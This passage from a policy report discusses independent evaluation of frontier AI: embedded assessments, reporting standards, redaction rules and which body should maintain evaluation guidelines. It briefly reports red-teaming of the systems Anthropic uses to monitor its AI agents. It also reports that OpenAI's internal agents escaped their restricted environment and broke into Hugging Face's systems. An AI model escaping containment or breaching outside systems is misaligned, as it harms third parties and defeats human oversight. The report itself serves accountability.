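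An assessment can reach different levels on different subjects. An evaluator might test a company's monitoring of its AI agents directly, but accept a manager's description of how the company protects its models from theft. Guidelines should therefore have evaluators state a level beside each conclusion, because a single level on the cover would make the weakest parts of the work look stronger than they are.

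### The first assessments inside developers

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. GovAI's paper, by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, describes the first two for frontier AI and presents both as useful but narrow.

The first exercise took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that the company uses to monitor and restrict its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. But only one person took part, the exercise covered only some of the company's systems at one point in time, and the public learned few details. Anthropic received the whole 26-page report, while only some of METR's own staff saw even a redacted version. METR has since run a similar exercise at OpenAI.

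The second followed an accident in the summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of trying to form an independent view, at OpenAI's premises, of what the agents had done. Two of the investigators came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. GovAI reports that they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

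METR then ran a larger study at Anthropic of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to about 28 person-weeks, compared with three for the March pilot. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

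GovAI recommends that embedded assessments become continuous, so that evaluators can follow changes, look into new concerns and check whether a company's fixes work. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. If AI ability doubles every four months, it grows about 1.7-fold between quarterly reports and eightfold between yearly ones. Where continuous assessment isn't possible yet, GovAI would temporarily accept periodic visits, with follow-ups after serious incidents.

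Under GovAI's rule, evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Evaluators could ask for anything else they needed, and a developer that refused would have to give them a specific reason. This works better than a fixed list of documents, because evaluators can't list in advance the records they don't know about. The AI Evaluator Forum sets a similar standard, with exceptions for customers' data, and adds candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

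Developers have good reasons to hesitate about letting evaluators work on site. Evaluators may come across secrets unrelated to the assessment, their findings could lead to legal trouble, and helping them takes up staff time. GovAI's suggested precautions include supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they take off site. Supervising interviews could undermine the evaluation, since employees may say less with a manager in the room. A company could instead log what evaluators open on its computers and leave interviews unsupervised.

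Security is another reason to work on site. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point left open by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. METR (2026) also describes six levels of secrecy for confidential information. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. A less careful evaluator would be an attractive target, and secrets are harder to steal from an evaluator if they never leave the developer's offices.

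### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) appeared soon after several companies had promised to let evaluators in. Its title sums up an objection to relying on access, which is that an evaluator's presence in a company shows nothing about its models. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what the researchers measured in any safety evaluation and which claims that supports, as scientists do when they discuss a new paper.

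In the March pilot, METR tested whether one skilled person could find weaknesses in part of Anthropic's defences in three weeks. The result is evidence that those defences had gaps, but it doesn't show how many remain or whether the systems outside the exercise were any better. Finding nothing would have been only modest evidence of safety.

At OpenAI, the investigators had unusual access for outsiders and could reconstruct much of the agents' behaviour from records. But they could not query the model, so they could not test whether it would do the same thing under different circumstances. This made their access more useful for explaining that incident than for predicting future ones.

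If a company announces that independent experts have "employee-like access", customers may mistake this for a finding that its models are safe. Guidelines could prevent some of that confusion by requiring evaluators to list, for each conclusion, what they examined themselves, what they relied on the company for, and what they asked for but didn't get.

### What a report should contain

Readers can't judge an evaluation if the report leaves out how the evaluators did it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and call the standard "version 1" because they expect to update it. STREAM therefore comes close to a cross-sector guideline, but it covers only reporting and has no fixed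 date for revision.

Its checklist has six parts: the threat the test relates to, the test's construction and scoring, the elicitation, the model's results, the baseline, and the interpretation. Small omissions can mislead readers. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI once turned a multiple-choice biology benchmark into open questions to make it harder and more realistic. A reader who didn't know this might compare the score with earlier multiple-choice scores and underestimate the model.

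The requirements for interpreting results go furthest beyond ordinary practice. A developer should state which results would establish or rule out a dangerous ability, and what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong. It should also report how much time its staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what they meant. An evaluator could apply most of this to the software-flaw test with little change, and McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending the standard to cybersecurity would be fairly easy.

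Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as a test question that contains part of a recipe for a weapon. STREAM lets developers leave these out if they share them with an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. Readers then know that someone outside the company has seen the missing material.

STREAM covers how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could describe a poor test perfectly. It also can't stop a company from lying. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. More detailed reporting is unlikely to have prevented that, but an outsider who could repeat the measurements might have caught it.

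### Different versions for different readers

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary or a redacted report, and giving the full text to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators.

All versions should state the same conclusion, but in different levels of detail. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to issue their findings whether or not they are favourable, document the basis for each finding, and record what they excluded and how that limits the result. All of this can go into the public version because it rarely reveals secrets.

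A finding of "insufficient evidence" is useful both when a test is weak and when a company withholds records. Suppose an evaluator wants to check whether a company's monitoring covers all its AI agents, but the company refuses to show the logs for half of them. If the only options are "pass" and "fail", the evaluator may feel bound to pass the company because they found nothing wrong. Publishing "insufficient evidence" alongside a note of the refused request gives the company a reason to produce the logs. Cautious evaluators could also use this finding to avoid a dispute, so they should have to name the evidence that would settle the question.

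### Anthropic's redactions as a test case

METR's autumn study of Anthropic is a hard case for any rule on redactions, because the assessors had deep access but the public saw little of their reasoning. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on it.

METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

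The remaining evidence does not settle the question. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny, an index of benchmark scores gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of the pace, so an outsider could use these numbers to argue either that the company had crossed it or that it hadn't. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and outsiders have even less evidence for checking that guess.

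Such heavy redaction was unusual. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the pilot with four companies, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no further redactions were important to its conclusions. Wijk and colleagues used almost the same sentence about OpenAI. A standard statement of this kind places no burden on a company and lets readers see at once that the November assessment was different.

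Even so, METR's access gave the public a more precise account of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

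A company may remove other material from the public version, but that version should not sound more certain than the private one. This rule would have required Anthropic to publish its doubt about the factor of two. Disclosing that doubt probably would not have helped a competitor build a better model.

### Secrecy and outside checking

The best argument for Anthropic's redactions is about safety as well as profit. If the evidence would help other companies speed up their research, publishing it could worsen the danger METR was studying. Anthropic also argues that some of its safety information could help malicious users, and that giving evaluators deep access lets it be accountable without publishing everything. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders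 can't tell how much commercial interest influenced any particular redaction.

On the other side, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their verdicts. Companies would then learn enough about each other's safety methods to try them, scientists outside the industry could join the debate over standards, and everyone could see which evaluators do careful work. Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, thinks a careful reader of that report could interpret the events about as well as the people who wrote it. Few readers of the November assessment could do the same.

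Cotra and Anthropic disagree less than it seems, because they are mostly concerned with different information. Cotra wants rivals to copy good monitoring and alignment methods, while Anthropic wants to stop them copying whatever makes its research faster. A company can usually report how it monitors agents without revealing what speeds up its research, but it often can't avoid revealing this when it reports how fast its research is going, since the best evidence may be a description of the techniques that work.

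Technical tools may reduce the conflict for some tests. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments. A double-blind test lets the evaluator hide the questions from the developer and the developer hide the model from the evaluator. That would suit secret benchmarks, but it would not help with interviews or internal records, where the difficult redactions arise.

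Existing proposals would narrow developers' rights to redact evaluators' reports but would not fully solve the problem. GovAI would let a developer redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum would set a time limit on the redaction process and allow redactions only for intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety. Either rule would probably have permitted many of Anthropic's redactions, because information that speeds up a competitor is an obvious trade secret. Neither proposal has someone other than the developer and the evaluator check whether a given passage belongs in a permitted category.

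Guidelines could therefore treat each kind of material differently. The time limits below are judgements.

| Material | What the public version must still contain | Who sees the rest | When the developer must release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions that could help somebody cause serious harm | The kind of test, the result and its uncertainty | A government institute or a second evaluator | Only once it is no longer dangerous |
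| A weakness in safeguards that the company hasn't fixed | That a weakness exists and how serious it is | The board, and other developers if they are exposed | When the company fixes it, with a review after 90 days |
| Trade secrets | The type of evidence, which conclusion it supports and how strongly | A referee | After 12 months, unless the referee agrees to an extension |
| Personal or customer data | Totals and averages | Only evaluators who need it | Never |
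| Unfavourable findings | Everything | – | Immediately |

The referee would be a technically qualified person who works for neither the developer nor the evaluator and who signs a confidentiality agreement. The referee would only compare the full and public versions, rule on whether each redaction fits a permitted category, and confirm that the public version expresses no more certainty than the full one. The developer would have 30 days to propose redactions. If a dispute lasted longer, the evaluator would publish the report without the disputed passages and note how many of those redactions the referee considered unjustified.

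In the Anthropic case, a referee might have approved most of the redactions, and readers would still have lacked the evidence in November 2026. But readers would have known that an outsider had found the secrecy justified, and most of the evidence would have been due for release a year later. If research is moving as fast as METR believes, many of the secrets will have lost much of their commercial value by then.

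As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, developers could respond to strict publication rules by sharing less or refusing access altogether. Guidelines should therefore let evaluators compromise on how soon trade secrets are published, but require them to turn down any agreement that would stop them from publishing their conclusions, describing the access they had or disclosing that a redaction affected the result.

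## Who should maintain the guidelines?

An evaluator that refuses a developer's terms may lose the work to a rival that accepts them. Refusing is easier when every evaluator follows the same rule and a respected organisation supports it. That organisation, the maintainer, would also publish each edition of the guidelines, keep the secret questions secure and take responsibility for tests that turn out to be wrong. Seven kinds of organisation could do this. The entries in the table are judgements.

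| Candidate | Expertise | Speed | Independence from developers | Independence from government | Funding | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | High if the budget allows | Months | Good, except that it needs their models | None | Taxes | Good at home, weaker abroad |
| Regulator, such as the EU AI Office | Moderate | About a year | Good | None | Taxes | Strong where its law applies |
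| Industry body | Highest on new models | Months | Poor | Good | Developers | Weak |
| Association of evaluators | High on testing | Months | Partial | Good | Grants and members | Moderate |
| Formal standards organisation | Mixed | About three years | Partial | Fairly good | Members and sales of standards | Strong internationally |
| Scientific body | High on methods | Slow if members are volunteers | Good | Fairly good | Uncertain | Strong among scientists |
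| Supervised private body | High if it pays well | Months to years | Good | Partial | Compulsory fees | Strong if a law creates it |

The candidates with the most distance from developers tend to have the least from government, and the reverse.

### Government institutes

A government institute has no AI product to sell, can handle classified information, and may have tested models that nobody else outside the developer has seen. Britain's is the best example. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute recruits skilled people despite paying less than companies. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use the British institute's free testing software, Inspect. If the British institute maintained the guidelines, it could release each new method together with the code to run it.

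UK AISI has begun to move in this direction. On 22 September 2026 the British prime minister committed the country to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with appropriate transparency. On 12 October, as its part in this work, the institute described the practices it considers most urgent. It plans to develop them with companies and other partners, and to keep them voluntary. Companies will probably speak more openly to a body that can't punish them. But they can ignore any practice they dislike, and the institute has a reason to avoid annoying them because it has no legal power to demand access to their models.

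Another government can also interrupt the institute's access. In September the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. A gap that long would use up more than half of a one-month testing period before release.

CAISSI, the American counterpart, has had a worse year. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November. Anthropic expects to spend at least twenty times as much each year on its embedded evaluation with Accenture. The US government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting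 director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

The Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, also reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't answer specific questions about this. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, which could happen even if the critics are right.

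NIST published its draft on human uplift later in November, so work on methods continued after the reports on particular systems had stopped. Advice on how to run a test may attract less political pressure than a judgment of a named product, although one autumn is weak evidence. But a maintainer needs to plan years ahead, and it is currently uncertain who will lead CAISI next spring.

Several governments could share the work, which would make it harder for any one of them to stop it. NAAIMES already does this on a small scale. According to UK AISI, its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. However, each member has its own political interests, and the network's first document drew heavily on American drafts.

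### The EU AI Office

A regulator has the legal authority that an institute lacks. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can require information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. It has also shown that a public body can organise drafting fairly quickly. The experts who wrote the EU code held their first plenary meeting on 30 September 2024 and published the final text on 10 July 2025, just over nine months later.

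But if the organisation asking for their advice may later fine them, developers have reason to treat each technical question as a negotiation over their legal duties and to hold back examples of tests that went badly. A detailed method written by a regulator is also hard to change quickly, because companies may challenge the change in court. The office would also struggle to gain acceptance outside Europe, especially in Washington.

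The office is therefore better placed to recognise good guidelines than to write them. It could announce that an evaluator who follows a particular edition meets the code's requirement for valid and reproducible tests, and withdraw that recognition if the next edition were worse.

### Industry bodies and evaluators' associations

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that oversees stockbrokers. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

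OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The body's working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

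According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of The Information's report, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should keep their voluntary promises, and set qualifications for auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would also test models itself, or how it would divide that work with CAISSI.

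Developers know their newest models best, can pay for the work, and don't have to wait for a legislature, so an industry body could probably publish a competent first edition sooner than anyone else. But SAFA, as its planners described it in September, would have no government supervisor, which is an important difference from FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA, and public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that even this arrangement can weaken over time, as the public members' own interests shift.

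The industry isn't united either. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea of an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Yet at the end of September, Meta and Nvidia joined Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in signing a White House commitment that includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Meta may therefore object less to outside checks than to letting three competitors decide what those checks are.

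An association of evaluators, such as the AI Evaluator Forum, would know from experience what goes wrong in tests and would have less reason than developers to make them easy. But its members earn money when guidelines call for more evaluation, and they could set qualifications that keep newcomers out. The association would be a good choice to write the chapters on access and logging, if someone else decided how much testing a model needs.

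### Standards organisations and scientific bodies

Formal standards organisations such as ISO have procedures for reaching agreement between countries, and buyers and courts already know how to cite their documents. But these organisations are slow, and their work on AI has been no exception. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards supporting the AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready.

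A three-year process suits the parts of the guidelines that need revising only that often. The maintainer could hand the principles to ISO once they had lasted through an edition or two, and keep control of the test sets and elicitation advice.

*Living guidelines for generative AI* (Bollen et al., 2023), a comment published in *Nature* that October, proposed a different kind of maintainer, an independent scientific body that would test and certify generative AI before it damaged science and public trust. The body's guidelines would be "living", like the medical guidelines on COVID-19 drugs. Such a body could be independent of both companies and governments, and could include psychologists, statisticians and biologists.

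Three years later, no such body certifies AI models, though some related projects have gone ahead. In March 2024 the European Commission and European research organisations issued "living guidelines" on generative AI in research, which advise scientists on using the tools but contain no tests of them. In August 2025 the United Nations created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which assesses published evidence but doesn't run tests or issue certificates. Governments have been willing to ask scientists for summaries, but not to require companies to get their approval.

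The proposal's certification work also requires steady money, secure computers and access to unreleased models. Scientists can't supply these by themselves, and in 2023 companies and governments controlled all three. The drafting half of the idea from *Nature* still looks practical because it requires much less. A scientific body could write and audit test questions without holding a frontier model.

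### A private body under public supervision

The US auditing profession regulated itself until 2002, when Congress responded to accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private body that oversees the firms that audit listed companies. By law, exactly two of its five full-time members must be current or former certified accountants. The SEC appoints the members, approves the board's standards and budget, and hears appeals against its penalties.

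The board writes the standards for company audits and registers the firms that perform them, but does no audits itself. It inspects samples of the firms' work, every year for the largest firms and at least every three years for the rest, and can fine them. Compulsory fees gave it a budget of about $400 million in 2025, about forty times CAISSI's.

There is some evidence that the board's inspections work. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some from countries that let the board's inspectors in and some from countries that kept them out. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business, and more often reported weaknesses in a client's financial controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the evidence from factory audits in Gujarat.

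The board's record also contains warnings for AI. It was slow to write its own standards. In 2003 it temporarily adopted the accounting profession's existing ones, and some were still in force more than twenty years later. It has also had trouble keeping information confidential. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, paid $50 million in 2019 over misconduct that included using leaked lists of the audits that the board's inspectors planned to check. A maintainer that held secret test questions would need to protect them from similar leaks.

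The third problem is politics. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be free to remove the board's members at will. The SEC removed the chair in 2021, and the next chair left in 2025 after the SEC's new head asked for her resignation. Both departures followed a change of president. But the ruling concerned a body that exercises government power. A maintainer that only publishes voluntary guidelines exercises much less, so its founders could probably give its members stronger protection against removal.

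### One official who sets the test and judges by it

The PCAOB at least leaves the audits to others, while the US government's classified cyber test for AI models assigns more of the work to the same agencies. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly develop the test, which measures how capable a model is at cyber operations. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines whether a model is above a certain threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model".

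Once a model is designated as covered, the government asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run essential infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this provision to create a compulsory licence.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. Suppose the test contains twenty faulty tasks that no model could solve. A dangerous model might then score below the threshold, and only the people who had approved the test could find the error. The director must consult other officials, but all those named work for the same government. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers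 and researchers "as appropriate", but no outsider has a right to see the results.

The federation suggests using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These are private or university-run organisations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that work mainly for the government and have secure buildings and cleared staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. They would assess the test and the models, and government agencies would keep the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the order doesn't define.

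This would make an unnoticed technical mistake much less likely. It would protect less against political pressure, since the centres rely for work on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. It would also take time and money. The order provides no new funding, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves the resources for building the test unclear. A mixed team from the research centres and a cleared university group might be a better check than the centres alone.

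Joint guidelines can't replace a test that must stay classified, but they could set the public conditions for it, including how many items someone outside the agency must audit and how the agency should report uncertainty to the developer.

### Four jobs for four bodies

Any maintainer that took on too many jobs would have the same problem as the NSA arrangement. Somebody has to draft the guidelines, accredit evaluators, test the models and enforce the consequences, but combining any two of these jobs in one body creates a different conflict of interest.

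Suppose a popular new model scores 90% on the software-flaw test, above the risk threshold of 85%. If the same body sets the threshold and decides whether the developer must add safeguards, it can avoid a dispute by deciding that 85% was too strict and raising the threshold. If a regulator decides on the safeguards and a separate body sets the threshold, the regulator has to ask for the change in public, and the other body can refuse.

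A body that both drafts guidelines and tests models can write guidelines that require its own services, and it has a reason to overlook faults in its own methods. A body that both accredits testers and tests models can keep out its competitors. Testing also conflicts with enforcement, because an inspector who has approved a model may not want to find a flaw they missed.

In product safety, separate bodies already do these jobs. ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. National accreditation bodies check the laboratories and certifiers, and international rules forbid accreditors to offer the services they accredit. Governments enforce the law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a similar arrangement for British AI testing, in which the AI Security Institute would help set requirements for evaluators and the UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that met them. They accept that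 the institute would need a wider mandate.

The Council on Foreign Relations proposes a slightly different division, separating safety specifications, shared testing tools and evaluation. No industry money would fund the specifications, but companies could pay for testing tools that every evaluator could use, through an engineering body such as MLCommons.

Security is another reason to separate drafting from testing. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that an organisation with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A maintainer that held test questions but no models would be a less attractive target, and a break-in would do less damage.

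### What separation costs

People learn to write good tests partly by running flawed ones. After its agents acted against real people, the AI Security Institute set its own conditions for resuming its riskiest cyber evaluations. The staff who had seen the failure redesigned the tests with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and published what they had changed. Separate guideline drafters would have learned about the problem later and in less detail. But the institute was judging the safety of its own fixes, and a separate maintainer could have given a second opinion.

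Handovers also take time. If an evaluator needs two weeks to report a faulty test, the maintainer two weeks to confirm it and the regulator two weeks to respond, six weeks pass before anything changes. And when a dangerous model gets through, each body can blame another. The evaluator can say it followed the guidelines, the maintainer that it never saw the model, and the regulator that it relied on the evaluator's report.

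Qualified testers are scarce, so spreading them too thinly may be the biggest drawback of having several organisations maintain the guidelines. If four organisations each hired their own virologists and statisticians, all four teams could be weak.

Some of this is avoidable. Evaluators could report faults directly to the maintainer within five working days, and their staff could spend six months at a time helping the drafters. The maintainer could try every new test with two evaluators before publishing it. If there are too few people to separate all the roles, the drafters should at least be separate from whoever decides what happens to a particular model, since that decision attracts the most financial and political pressure. A small accreditation unit could share an office with the drafters for a few years with little harm.

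### When competitors write the rules together

Any committee that includes rival companies can break competition law. In the early 1980s, steel companies wanted to keep plastic electrical conduit out of a widely used safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that published the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying of government, even though many states and cities adopted the code as law.

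In an earlier case, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the standards organisation itself liable for a scheme from which it had gained nothing. A manufacturer's executive sat on the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped arrange an official letter suggesting that a competitor's safety device didn't comply, and salespeople used the letter against the competitor.

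AI guidelines offer similar opportunities. Suppose the committee requires a human trial that costs $5 million. That is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. Even if the trial is justified, it would protect the largest companies from the smallest. Developers of open models have a particular reason to worry. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that SAFA could become a barrier to entry that leaves them little part in writing the standards. SAFA would use its own benchmarks to decide which models need evaluation.

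Companies could also use safety meetings to agree on prices or release dates. Even an agreement to delay dangerous models, which might benefit the public, carries legal risk if competitors make it privately. Drafters can reduce the risk by limiting the guidelines to evaluation methods, because an agreement on how to test for an ability is much safer than an agreement not to release before a certain date.

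A 2004 US law gives some antitrust protection to organisations that develop standards through an open and balanced process. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standards against the harm to competition, and an organisation that notifies the authorities in advance is liable only for actual damages instead of triple. The protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part, so their lawyers will still be cautious. Giving developers only three of fifteen votes also reduces the antitrust risk, because a company can't easily use a committee that its industry doesn't control to exclude a rival.

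### A sample charter

The evidence favours a small, independent body that only drafts the guidelines, with public supervision of its finances and procedures. Like the PCAOB, it would have fixed terms for its members and outside oversight. It would also be open to many disciplines, as in the *Nature* proposal, and take technical advice from developers. Its charter could read as follows.

1. Purpose. The body drafts, publishes, revises and withdraws evaluation guidelines for frontier AI. It does not accredit evaluators, test models for clients or penalise anyone.
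2. Seats. A board of five manages staff and money. Government AI institutes, national science academies, consumer organisations, evaluators and developers each choose one member for a single five-year term. The board appoints the fifteen members of the drafting committee from open nominations, for three years, renewable once. The board cannot change the committee's text.
3. Voting. Nine of the fifteen votes, including six from members without ties to developers, adopt a recommendation. Withdrawing an edition needs seven of the ten untied votes, as loosening a risk threshold does.
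4. Competition. Members do not discuss prices, release dates or product plans. A competition lawyer attends every meeting, and the body publishes the minutes within a month.
5. Funding. Governments, and foundations that hold no shares in developers, pay for drafting. No funder provides more than a third. Developers may pay into a separate account for shared testing tools. The body keeps a reserve equal to one year's spending.
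6. Supervision. Public auditors check the accounts and procedures every year. A government may refuse to recognise an edition, with published reasons, but may not alter it.
7. Appeals. Anyone whom a recommendation affects may appeal within 60 days on the grounds of a factual error, a breach of this charter or an undisclosed conflict of interest. Three experts from outside the committee decide within 30 days. They may suspend a recommendation and return it to the committee, but may not rewrite it.
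8. Withdrawal. If the committee withdraws an edition, the previous one returns to force without its expired tests. Evaluators have 60 days to state which of their conclusions still hold.
9. Closure. If the body closes, the secret questions pass to a public institute that the board has named in advance.

The cost would be modest by the industry's standards. Suppose the maintainer has 30 staff, at $250,000 each including overheads, and looks after 20 test sets of 150 questions. Replacing a third of each set every six months requires 2,000 new questions a year. If questions passed auditing at the same rate as Google's (136 out of 251), the maintainer would need about 3,700 candidates. At an assumed $1,000 per candidate, questions would cost $3.7 million a year and staff $7.5 million. The total of $11.2 million, which excludes human trials, is slightly more than CAISSI's budget.

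The limit of a third for each funder matters because governments change their minds. If a government that paid a third withdrew, the reserve would cover the gap for three years. If governments declined to pay at all, a compulsory fee on developers, set by a public authority, would be an acceptable second choice. The fee would break the Council on Foreign Relations' rule against industry money, but no company could threaten to stop paying.

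The narrow grounds for appeal would keep developers from reopening every vote they lose. For example, a company could appeal because 12 of the 100 answers in a test were wrong, but not because it preferred a higher threshold. The recommendation would stay in force during the appeal unless the three experts suspended it, so a company couldn't use an appeal to gain time before a release.

Withdrawing a whole edition should be rare, since the committee can usually suspend a single test with an emergency notice. It might be necessary if somebody leaked all the anchor questions, or if the committee found that a recommended setting had hidden dangerous abilities across several domains. A developer that had relied on that edition would then have a reassuring report with an unsupported conclusion. The charter would require the evaluator to say so within 60 days, even if the model was already on sale.

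## What would make developers follow the guidelines, and do outside evaluations change what they do?

The sample charter would require an evaluator to withdraw a conclusion that no longer held, but it couldn't make the developer withdraw the model. Developers could ignore the guidelines altogether unless they had an outside reason to follow them.

### How a voluntary text gains force

The most direct way to make developers follow the guidelines is for a law to cite them, as many American states and cities did with the electrical code at issue in the *Allied Tube* case. The guidelines then bind everyone the law covers, whether or not they had a say in them.

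A presumption of compliance leaves companies more choice. The law sets an aim and treats a company that follows a recognised document as having met it, unless somebody shows otherwise. A company can use another method but has to prove that it works. Similarly, a 2018 Ohio law gives a company a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conformed to a listed framework, such as NIST's. When the publisher revises that framework, the company has a year to conform to the new version. A year would be too long for AI test sets, but legislators could copy the idea with a three-month limit.

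Governments can also require their suppliers to follow guidelines. Since the end of 2017, American defence contractors have had to follow a NIST guideline on protecting sensitive information. For years the Pentagon relied mostly on contractors' own assurances that they complied. After checks found that many had not, it began phasing in certification in November 2025. Purchasing rules can start without a new law, but they cover only the products that a company sells, so they would do little about a model that a developer uses internally.

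Insurers have a financial reason to ask for tests, and one American start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, already links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard. This incentive is weakest for the worst harms. An insurer whose payout is capped at $50 million loses the same amount whether the damage is $100 million or $100 billion, so it has no reason to pay for tests that distinguish between the two.

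In a negligence lawsuit, published guidelines can show what a careful company would have done, but following them is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few other owners supplied radios. AI companies are starting to face negligence claims. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, in which the plaintiffs argue that the company can't excuse itself by pointing out that its agents acted on their own. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

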